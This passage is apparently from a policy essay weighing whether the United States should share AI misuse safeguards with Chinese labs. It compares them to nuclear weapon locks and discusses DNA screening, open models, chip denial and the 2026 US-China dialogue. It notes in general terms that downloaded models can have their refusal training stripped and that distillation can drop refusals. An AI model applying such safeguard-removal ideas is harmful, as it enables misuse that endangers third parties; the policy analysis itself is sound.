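Ding's study has a practical motive. He reports that Jason Matheny, who served on the US National Security Commission on AI, wished for an equivalent of the locks for AI, an idea now called "Permissive Action Links for AI". Matheny was the founding director of a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, according to CSET's *AI War Games and the Challenge of China*. In a 2020 interview with the podcast Eye on AI, he described the commission's work on cooperation with allies, which is much easier to win support for in Washington than cooperation with China.

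*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, part of the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, recommends research on features that stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming an AI-enabled weapon. The commission writes that the United States could, "if appropriate", share these methods with Russia and China to prevent such weapons from spreading or escaping control.

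An endnote adds a good deal of doubt. The commissioners weren't sure that AI has an equivalent of the locks, by which they meant a technology that reduces the risk of unauthorised or accidental escalation without making the weapon much better at fighting. If one appears, they want governments to consider cooperation case by case. (They also date the sharing with the Soviet Union to the 1970s, where Ding and Bucknall's group have the early 1960s.)

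The commission's proposal is closer to the sharing of nuclear weapon locks than the sharing of AI misuse safeguards is, because it concerns weapons that armies hold and features that keep the wrong person from using them. Its test can still be applied to chatbots. A filter for biological training data passes easily, but a defence against hijacking does badly because it could also protect military AI agents.

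RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the precedent to China and AI. It says the United States may again want to make a competitor safer out of self-interest, but warns against helping China's AI capabilities in the process. It suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management and incident reporting. Two of the most prominent American texts that cite the locks therefore stop well short of recommending that the United States hand over an AI safeguard today.

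### How AI models differ from warheads

States developed nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while private companies with strong commercial motives build most AI, faster than governments can regulate it (*Foreign Affairs*, September 2026). So a Soviet leader who liked the idea of a lock could order it fitted to every warhead. Chinese leaders could give a similar order for AI safeguards, but several companies would have to carry it out, on products they replace every few months.

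Possession matters even more, because a warhead sits in a guarded bunker and its lock only has to hold until the guards arrive. Anybody with a downloaded model can attack its safeguards at home for as long as they like, and few safeguards survive that. The *Foreign Affairs* article also notes that people can copy, transfer and adapt models, unlike the materials for a bomb, which inspectors can track. Someone who strips the safeguards from one copy of a model can give the unlocked copy to everybody else, whereas a thief who breaks the lock on a warhead has only that warhead.

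Owners may also have less reason to keep a misuse safeguard on than a nuclear weapon lock. A lock stops a government's own people from using the weapon without permission, which every government wants. A misuse safeguard restricts customers, so a company competing on price has a reason to switch it off, and a government may not want it to stop its own spies.

American officials had no sales to lose by sharing information about their locks, because nobody chose between American and Soviet warheads based on which had the better lock. Among AI safeguards, only those that protect people other than the customer, such as the biological data filter, could be shared with almost no loss of sales.

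AI safeguards are in one way easier to share than nuclear weapon locks. A state has to reveal some of its weapons programme to discuss advanced locks, and most of what it reveals is secret. Much AI safeguards research is already public, and anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model to see whether a shared method worked, whereas American officials had no such way to check a Soviet warhead.

### Which safeguards are simple and which are complex

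Ding's distinction can be applied to misuse safeguards by asking what the recipient's engineers would need from the sender's engineers. Ding studied nuclear methods, so the classification below is a judgment that extends his work.

| Safeguard | What the recipient needs | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| List of dangerous topics to leave out of training data | a document | basic lock |
| Procedure for testing weights before publishing them | a document, some advice | basic lock |
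| Finished filter for weapons questions | a program, then regular updates | basic lock at first, complex lock later |
| General system for building filters | code, and help choosing examples and limits | complex lock |
| Account monitoring | analysts' experience of real cases | complex lock |
| Adversarial training | long practice, and work on the rival's own model | complex lock |

The biological data filter is mostly like the basic locks. Its principle takes a sentence to explain, and OpenAI could reuse its filter from one model to the next. Filtering still takes some know-how, such as where to draw the line between a paper on vaccines and a paper on making a virus more dangerous. A laboratory that draws the line badly will remove useful biology or keep harmful material.

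Adversarial training is the clearest case of a complex method. The written instructions are short, but the results depend on which attacks the engineers think of, how they mix them with ordinary training and how they notice that a model has started refusing too much. To help a Chinese laboratory do this well, American engineers would probably have to work with its unreleased model and describe attacks that still succeed against American models. Both sides would expose secrets, as they would have if they had worked together on warheads.

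The basic methods are the easiest to share, but the rival may already have them. In 1961, American officials could offer the Soviet Union an idea it might not have had. Moonshot, however, already filters its training data, so only an unpublished part of the method, such as a tested filter for biology, might be new to a Chinese laboratory. The complex methods would add more, but they require the kind of trust that Ding found in only one of his four cases.

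Trust between the United States and China is scarce at present. The two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but rivalry has since derailed official cooperation there, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), an American non-profit. NTI helped to host a meeting of experts from both countries at the centre in July 2026, one of several held since 2018 in an unofficial dialogue. If cooperation on nuclear security now depends on unofficial meetings, despite a plain common interest and long practice, engineers who work on AI safeguards can't expect much more.

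A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review says the challenge is to persuade Chinese officials that AI safety isn't another name for holding China back. Its author considers trust unrealistic but thinks each side could learn more about what the other is doing. If so, the two countries could manage the equivalent of the basic locks but not the complex ones, at least for now.

A RAND paper draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history, that contact between experts can make cooperation possible years later. American and Chinese engineers could begin with subjects that reveal few secrets, such as how to test a model before release. The Chinese case from the 1990s shows that building cooperation this way can take a long time and that a scandal can end it quickly.

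## Other ways for the threatened state to reduce the harm

A town downstream of a polluting factory can pay for a filter on the factory's waste pipe. It can also build its own waterworks, help a cleaner competitor win the factory's customers, or stop selling the factory coal. All four are responses to the same externality, so the externality alone doesn't show which one the town should choose.

A state harmed by a rival's poorly guarded models has similar options, and the fifth premise is that none of them achieves what sharing would with fewer drawbacks. A government comparing them needs to know how much harm each prevents, how much advantage it gives the rival and how much it depends on the rival's goodwill.

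### Defence at home

Patching, or installing fixes for known software flaws, protects a hospital against attacks on those flaws whichever AI model the attacker uses. An attacker may get around a shared safeguard by switching models after a refusal, but switching does not help them exploit a flaw that has been fixed.

Suppose attackers start using a new flaw five days after it becomes known. If a company installs the fix after 10 days instead of 30, attackers have five days to get in instead of 25, a cut of 80 percent. AI agents will probably shorten the attackers' preparation. If attackers start after one day, the same improvement cuts their time from 29 days to 9, or by 69 percent. Even if only a third of attacks rely on such flaws, and harm falls in proportion to the time available, faster patching would prevent about 23 percent of the harm, compared with the earlier rough estimate of 1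 percent for a shared filter on hacking material.

Patching takes staff time and sometimes breaks working systems, and it wouldn't have stopped the attack on the Greek government body, where the hackers used old login keys. But a victim can also replace stolen keys on its own. So the fifth premise looks weak for cyberattacks.

A state can fix its own systems without helping its rival. Fixing open-source software, which companies in both countries run, would protect the rival too, and the two states could do it together. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied the prospects for AI talks at GovAI, asked two groups of experts to rate how feasible twelve topics were. Those who had taken part in official US-China dialogues rated only two as more than 50 percent feasible. One was nuclear risk, and the other was using new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software.

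In biology, the main defence outside the models is to screen orders of synthetic DNA. A company that makes DNA can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. This works even against someone using a downloaded model without safeguards, because the attacker still needs the DNA. Screening costs the companies some money but does not improve the rival's AI products.

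DNA screening still depends on other countries, however. An attacker refused by an American DNA company can order from a foreign one that doesn't screen, and a pathogen released abroad can still reach the United States. China has DNA companies too, so American screening works much better if China also screens. Hirshleifer's island analogy applies here as well, with DNA suppliers in place of AI models. The two governments may find it easier to agree on DNA screening than on AI safeguards, since neither would have to reveal how its AI models work, though a detailed list of dangerous sequences is itself sensitive.

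Home defence also leaves most victims unprotected. In the recorded cyberattacks, third parties far outnumbered American victims, and faster patching at an American hospital won't protect a small foreign ministry. A government that gives harm abroad a tenth of the weight it gives harm at home may accept that, but someone who cares about all the victims equally shouldn't.

### Safer open models from the sharing state

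The threatened state could also publish good open-weight models with better safeguards and hope that people use them instead of the rival's. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States is well placed to do this because it leads in safety research and hosts an estimated three-quarters of the world's computing capacity. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to laboratories that deliver open models meeting set standards of performance and safety. He also wants agencies that need to adapt a model or run it on their own computers to favour American open models when they buy.

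The Manhattan Institute would instead offer the laboratories legal protection. American laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, so that they can cooperate against security threats without being sued for colluding. The institute says that in return they should publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. It admits that few models would be suitable, because each has to be strong enough to beat the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so revealing that competitors can copy the laboratory's best work.

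Both proposals would help American industry, which makes them much easier to defend in Washington than giving safeguards to DeepSeek. They also require nothing from Beijing. But they would do little to stop criminals. Chinese open models sell largely because they are cheap and easy to adapt, so a good American alternative could attract many ordinary customers. If the American model refuses to help with an attack and the Chinese one doesn't, a criminal will use the Chinese one to carry it out.

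An American open model could add to the danger, because people can remove its refusal training too. Hedlin hopes for guardrails that users can't easily remove, but developers don't yet know how to build them. A strong American release might also lead to looser checks in China. DeepSeek's policy requires stricter checks only for models at least as good as the best open ones, so when an American laboratory releases a better open model, some DeepSeek models need only standard checks.

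The proposals do more for safety if Chinese laboratories learn from the releases. Engineers in Beijing can download an American model, test how well its data filtering holds up and read the accompanying paper. Publishing the model therefore shares the safeguard with everybody, including the rival. Hedlin accepts this, and compares giving China new methods for safer open models to the American help with nuclear safety.

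He also argues that having leading American open-weight models would make it easier to negotiate a common standard with China. If only China has such models, an American proposal to restrict them looks like an attempt to hold China back. If both countries publish them, each gives up something comparable by accepting the standard. That seems right, but a government would be spending a great deal of money to make an agreement possible, with no assurance that it would get one.

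### Cutting the rival off

Harm across borders can also be a reason to restrict a rival's AI instead of sharing safeguards. If Chinese models endanger Americans, an American official might reasonably prefer that China had less capable models. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the technological lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On November 16, 2026, four days before Bessent's remarks, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres.

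Much of the argument over access concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers so that it imitates the other. The technique is common and legitimate when the imitated model's owner agrees. On September 8, the National Security Agency and two other US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models this way. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

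Anthropic says that Chinese firms have copied its models, among others, and that the copies lack safeguards. If so, copying produces poorly guarded Chinese versions of well-guarded American models, and stopping it would serve safety as well as commercial interests.

The claim is plausible but probably too simple. A copy made from the model's answers doesn't include the misuse filter on Anthropic's servers. The answers may include refusals, which would teach the copy to refuse, but the copying laboratory can delete those before training. But the filter limits what the copy can learn, which The Decoder suggested as the reason for Kimi K3's weak cyber skills. A copy might gain general ability quickly and dangerous skills more slowly, until somebody trains it further.

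Denial prevents harm mainly by delaying dangerous abilities. In the earlier example, where defenders needed 24 months to prepare, keeping an ability out of open models for another six months prevented a quarter of the total harm. It is uncertain whether chip limits or better protection against copying could achieve a six-month delay. The lag between open and closed models on cyber tasks shrank while American chip controls were already in force, though it might have shrunk faster without them. Denial also has no effect on models that people have already downloaded.

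Grieco's formula helps to explain why denial appeals to governments anyway. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that denial spares the sharing state 3 units of harm, costs it 2 in lost chip sales and leaves the rival 6 worse off. Then U rises by 1 + 7k, compared with 3 − 2k for sharing safeguards with f at 0.5 in the worked example. Sharing raises U more at k = 0, but denial raises it more once k passes about 0.22, even though denial does less for the sharing state's own people.

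Retaliation would weaken the case for denial. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November chip limits, and China can restrict exports of minerals that American industry needs, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. If retaliation added 3 units to the sharing state's losses and everything else stayed the same, denial would beat sharing only above a k of about 0.83. Denial may also become less effective with use. Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can get with a licence, because China was building its own supply, though he thought China was many years behind.

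### From threat reports to the safeguards themselves

A state that decides to share can start with something other than its best filter, such as a warning about an attack, the results of tests on the rival's models, the methods behind those tests, or safeguards that fix the weaknesses found.

| What the sharing state passes on | What the rival could do with it | Main cost to the sharing state |
|---|---|---|
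| Threat report | Close attackers' accounts, warn companies that host its models | Reveals what its investigators can see |
| Evaluation results | Repair the weakest points | Attackers may learn which model is easiest to misuse |
| Testing methods | Test its own models before release | Small, unless the tests contain dangerous questions or help improve the model |
| Safeguards | Adopt them | From almost nothing for a biological data filter to a large commercial loss for adversarial training |

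Threat reports are most useful when the attacker uses the rival's own service, because the developer can then close the account. If a criminal runs a DeepSeek model on a private machine, the company can do little with the warning. CAISI already publishes evaluation results, so Chinese developers can see much of this information without an agreement. They lack details, such as which of 30 jailbreaks worked and on which questions, and a government would want to send those privately.

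Sharing testing methods could influence a rival developer's decision to publish a model, which it cannot reverse. DeepSeek has promised to test models as an outsider would run them, and a better test might persuade it to keep a dangerous model private. A developer could ignore the result, so the benefit depends on its motives, much as it does with a shared filter. Unlike a filter, though, a method for finding weaknesses gives the rival little to sell.

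The sender may also learn something in return. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that talking to Chinese officials gives Washington "visibility into where China is going", including its failures (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Her argument was about national security, and part of it was that Americans might want to exploit what they learned. Chinese officials can read such remarks, which may make them careful about what they reveal.

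Some Chinese experts, including Liu Chong of a state think tank, also think that countries can cooperate without sharing core technologies. They could then share warnings and testing methods, but probably not a general system for building filters. This view also suggests that an American offer limited to the simpler items wouldn't necessarily disappoint China.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

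The American and Chinese governments discussed an official AI dialogue when Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led its first round in the United States in September, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. During Xi's state visit later that month, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which nearly match, but the American one calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

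The channel could prevent a different kind of harm than a misuse safeguard does. If an AI agent in China broke into an American power company, Washington would want to know quickly whether Beijing had ordered it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS told The Straits Times that the mechanism rests on shared vulnerabilities and doesn't require the two states to trust each other first. But it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

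Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, set out an agenda for the November China-US AI dialogue after speaking to people involved in the negotiations. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026) puts a common classification of risks first, arguing that the two sides can't coordinate if they define a major risk differently. It then calls for rules on which incidents states must report and how fast, with consequences for states that don't comply. It also calls for a larger role for other countries, but doesn't include sharing safeguards on the agenda.

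Bessent came closer on November 10, when he said in a New York speech that he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange is the third step on the scale above. He stated it only as an expectation, and added that the two countries' interests wouldn't always coincide.

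The November 19 meeting in Shenzhen produced less on misuse than the speech suggested it might. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. VOA found that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how anyone would check compliance. The official Chinese account included a general pledge to cooperate more on AI.

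On November 20, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, although he had resisted regulation at home. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when negotiations would start. The term could cover misuse safeguards, the incident channel or only the understanding on military decisions.

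United Daily News reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on November 27. Neither government seems to have published results from that round by early December, so it is unclear whether the exchange of testing practices has begun. Writing in the Chinese business magazine Caixin on November 24, Gilad Abiri suggested that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. His suggestion fits Bessent's expectation but goes further, because exchanging practices doesn't oblige anyone to follow them.

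The latest signs are friendly but have little to do with AI. On December 1, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, denied that the United States was "pursuing the strangulation of China". Trump was due to meet Xi again within days, for the fourth time that year. The two militaries had also held working meetings in November on crisis communication and unsafe encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). An agreement on preventing accidents between the two militaries was moving slowly, partly because officials in Washington disagreed about it.

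### Why earlier talks failed

Kimmel, who wrote before the September summit, describes several ways earlier talks between the two countries broke down. Some ended because of unrelated crises. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change. An exchange of biological safeguards could stop just as suddenly over Taiwan or a chip dispute.

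The incident channel could fail when it is needed, as an earlier crisis line did. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis phone line, but the Chinese military didn't connect the call. A safeguard already built into a model is less fragile because it keeps working when the governments stop speaking.

A third failure was a promise that nobody could enforce. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to support hacking to steal trade secrets when the intent was to help their own companies, but neither trusted the other to judge intent. A promise to use a shared filter properly would also be unenforceable, though an outsider can at least download an open-weight model and test it.

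Kimmel also takes seriously the suspicion that both governments may want to hold talks and do nothing, since talks let each appear responsible and give a summit something to announce. He still thinks talks are worthwhile and recommends a small working group that starts with exchanges of information that demand little of either side. In his poll, the topics that scored best on feasibility and value together included chemical, biological and nuclear threats that AI might enable, biosecurity controls on models, and risks from non-state actors. These are close to the cases where the argument for sharing safeguards is strongest. The poll shows what experienced people think is possible, but officials who spent years in frustrating talks may be too gloomy and unofficial negotiators too hopeful.

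Nobody seems to expect much more soon. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of Brookings calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead. If that is right, k falls when a government feels safely ahead, and an American safeguard would be easiest to share before China catches up.

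### Which remedies replace sharing

Home defence reduces the benefit of sharing, because a state that has already protected itself has less harm left to avoid. In the worked example, the sharing state lost 10 units to misuse, and at k = 0 sharing left it better off if f exceeded 0.20. If better patching and screening had already halved those losses, f would have to exceed 0.40. With losses halved and k = 1, the threshold would exceed 1, so sharing could never leave the state better off.

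That result assumes that home defence and shared safeguards stop many of the same attacks. It also uses the sales figures for general hardening. A state would lose almost no sales by sharing a biological data filter, so the filter needs to prevent much less to be worth sharing. Suppose DNA screening stops half of biological attacks and a shared data filter would independently stop 15 percent. Together they stop 57.5 percent, so sharing the filter still adds 7.5 percentage points, half of what it would add without screening.

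| Remedy | Harm it prevents | Advantage to the rival | Need for the rival's goodwill | Effect on the case for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching and better security at home | Large for cyberattacks, at home only | None to small | None | Replaces much of it |
| DNA screening | Possibly large for biology | Almost none | Some, for foreign suppliers | Replaces part of it |
| Safer American open models | Small at first | Small, since the rival can copy the methods | Little | Mostly adds to it |
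| Denying chips and model access | Uncertain, mostly delay | Negative | None, but invites retaliation | Works against it |
| Threat reports and testing methods | Small to moderate | Small | A good deal | Adds to it |

Testing methods strengthen the case for sharing safeguards because they help the rival notice that it needs one and help the sharing state check whether the safeguard it shared worked. Regular threat reports would also give engineers on both sides some practice at dealing with each other before anyone asks them to exchange something sensitive.

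Denial and sharing are harder to combine. The companies that American agencies accuse of copying are among those whose models most need better safeguards, and an official would struggle to defend helping DeepSeek a few months after the National Security Agency accused it of a malicious campaign. Chinese engineers might also wonder why a government that limits their chips wants to improve their filters. Washington could offer to ease some limits for laboratories that adopt agreed safeguards. Kimmel, however, would keep export controls in the economic talks, where officials already discuss them. Tying safeguards to chips would also mean that every quarrel about chips put the safeguards at risk.
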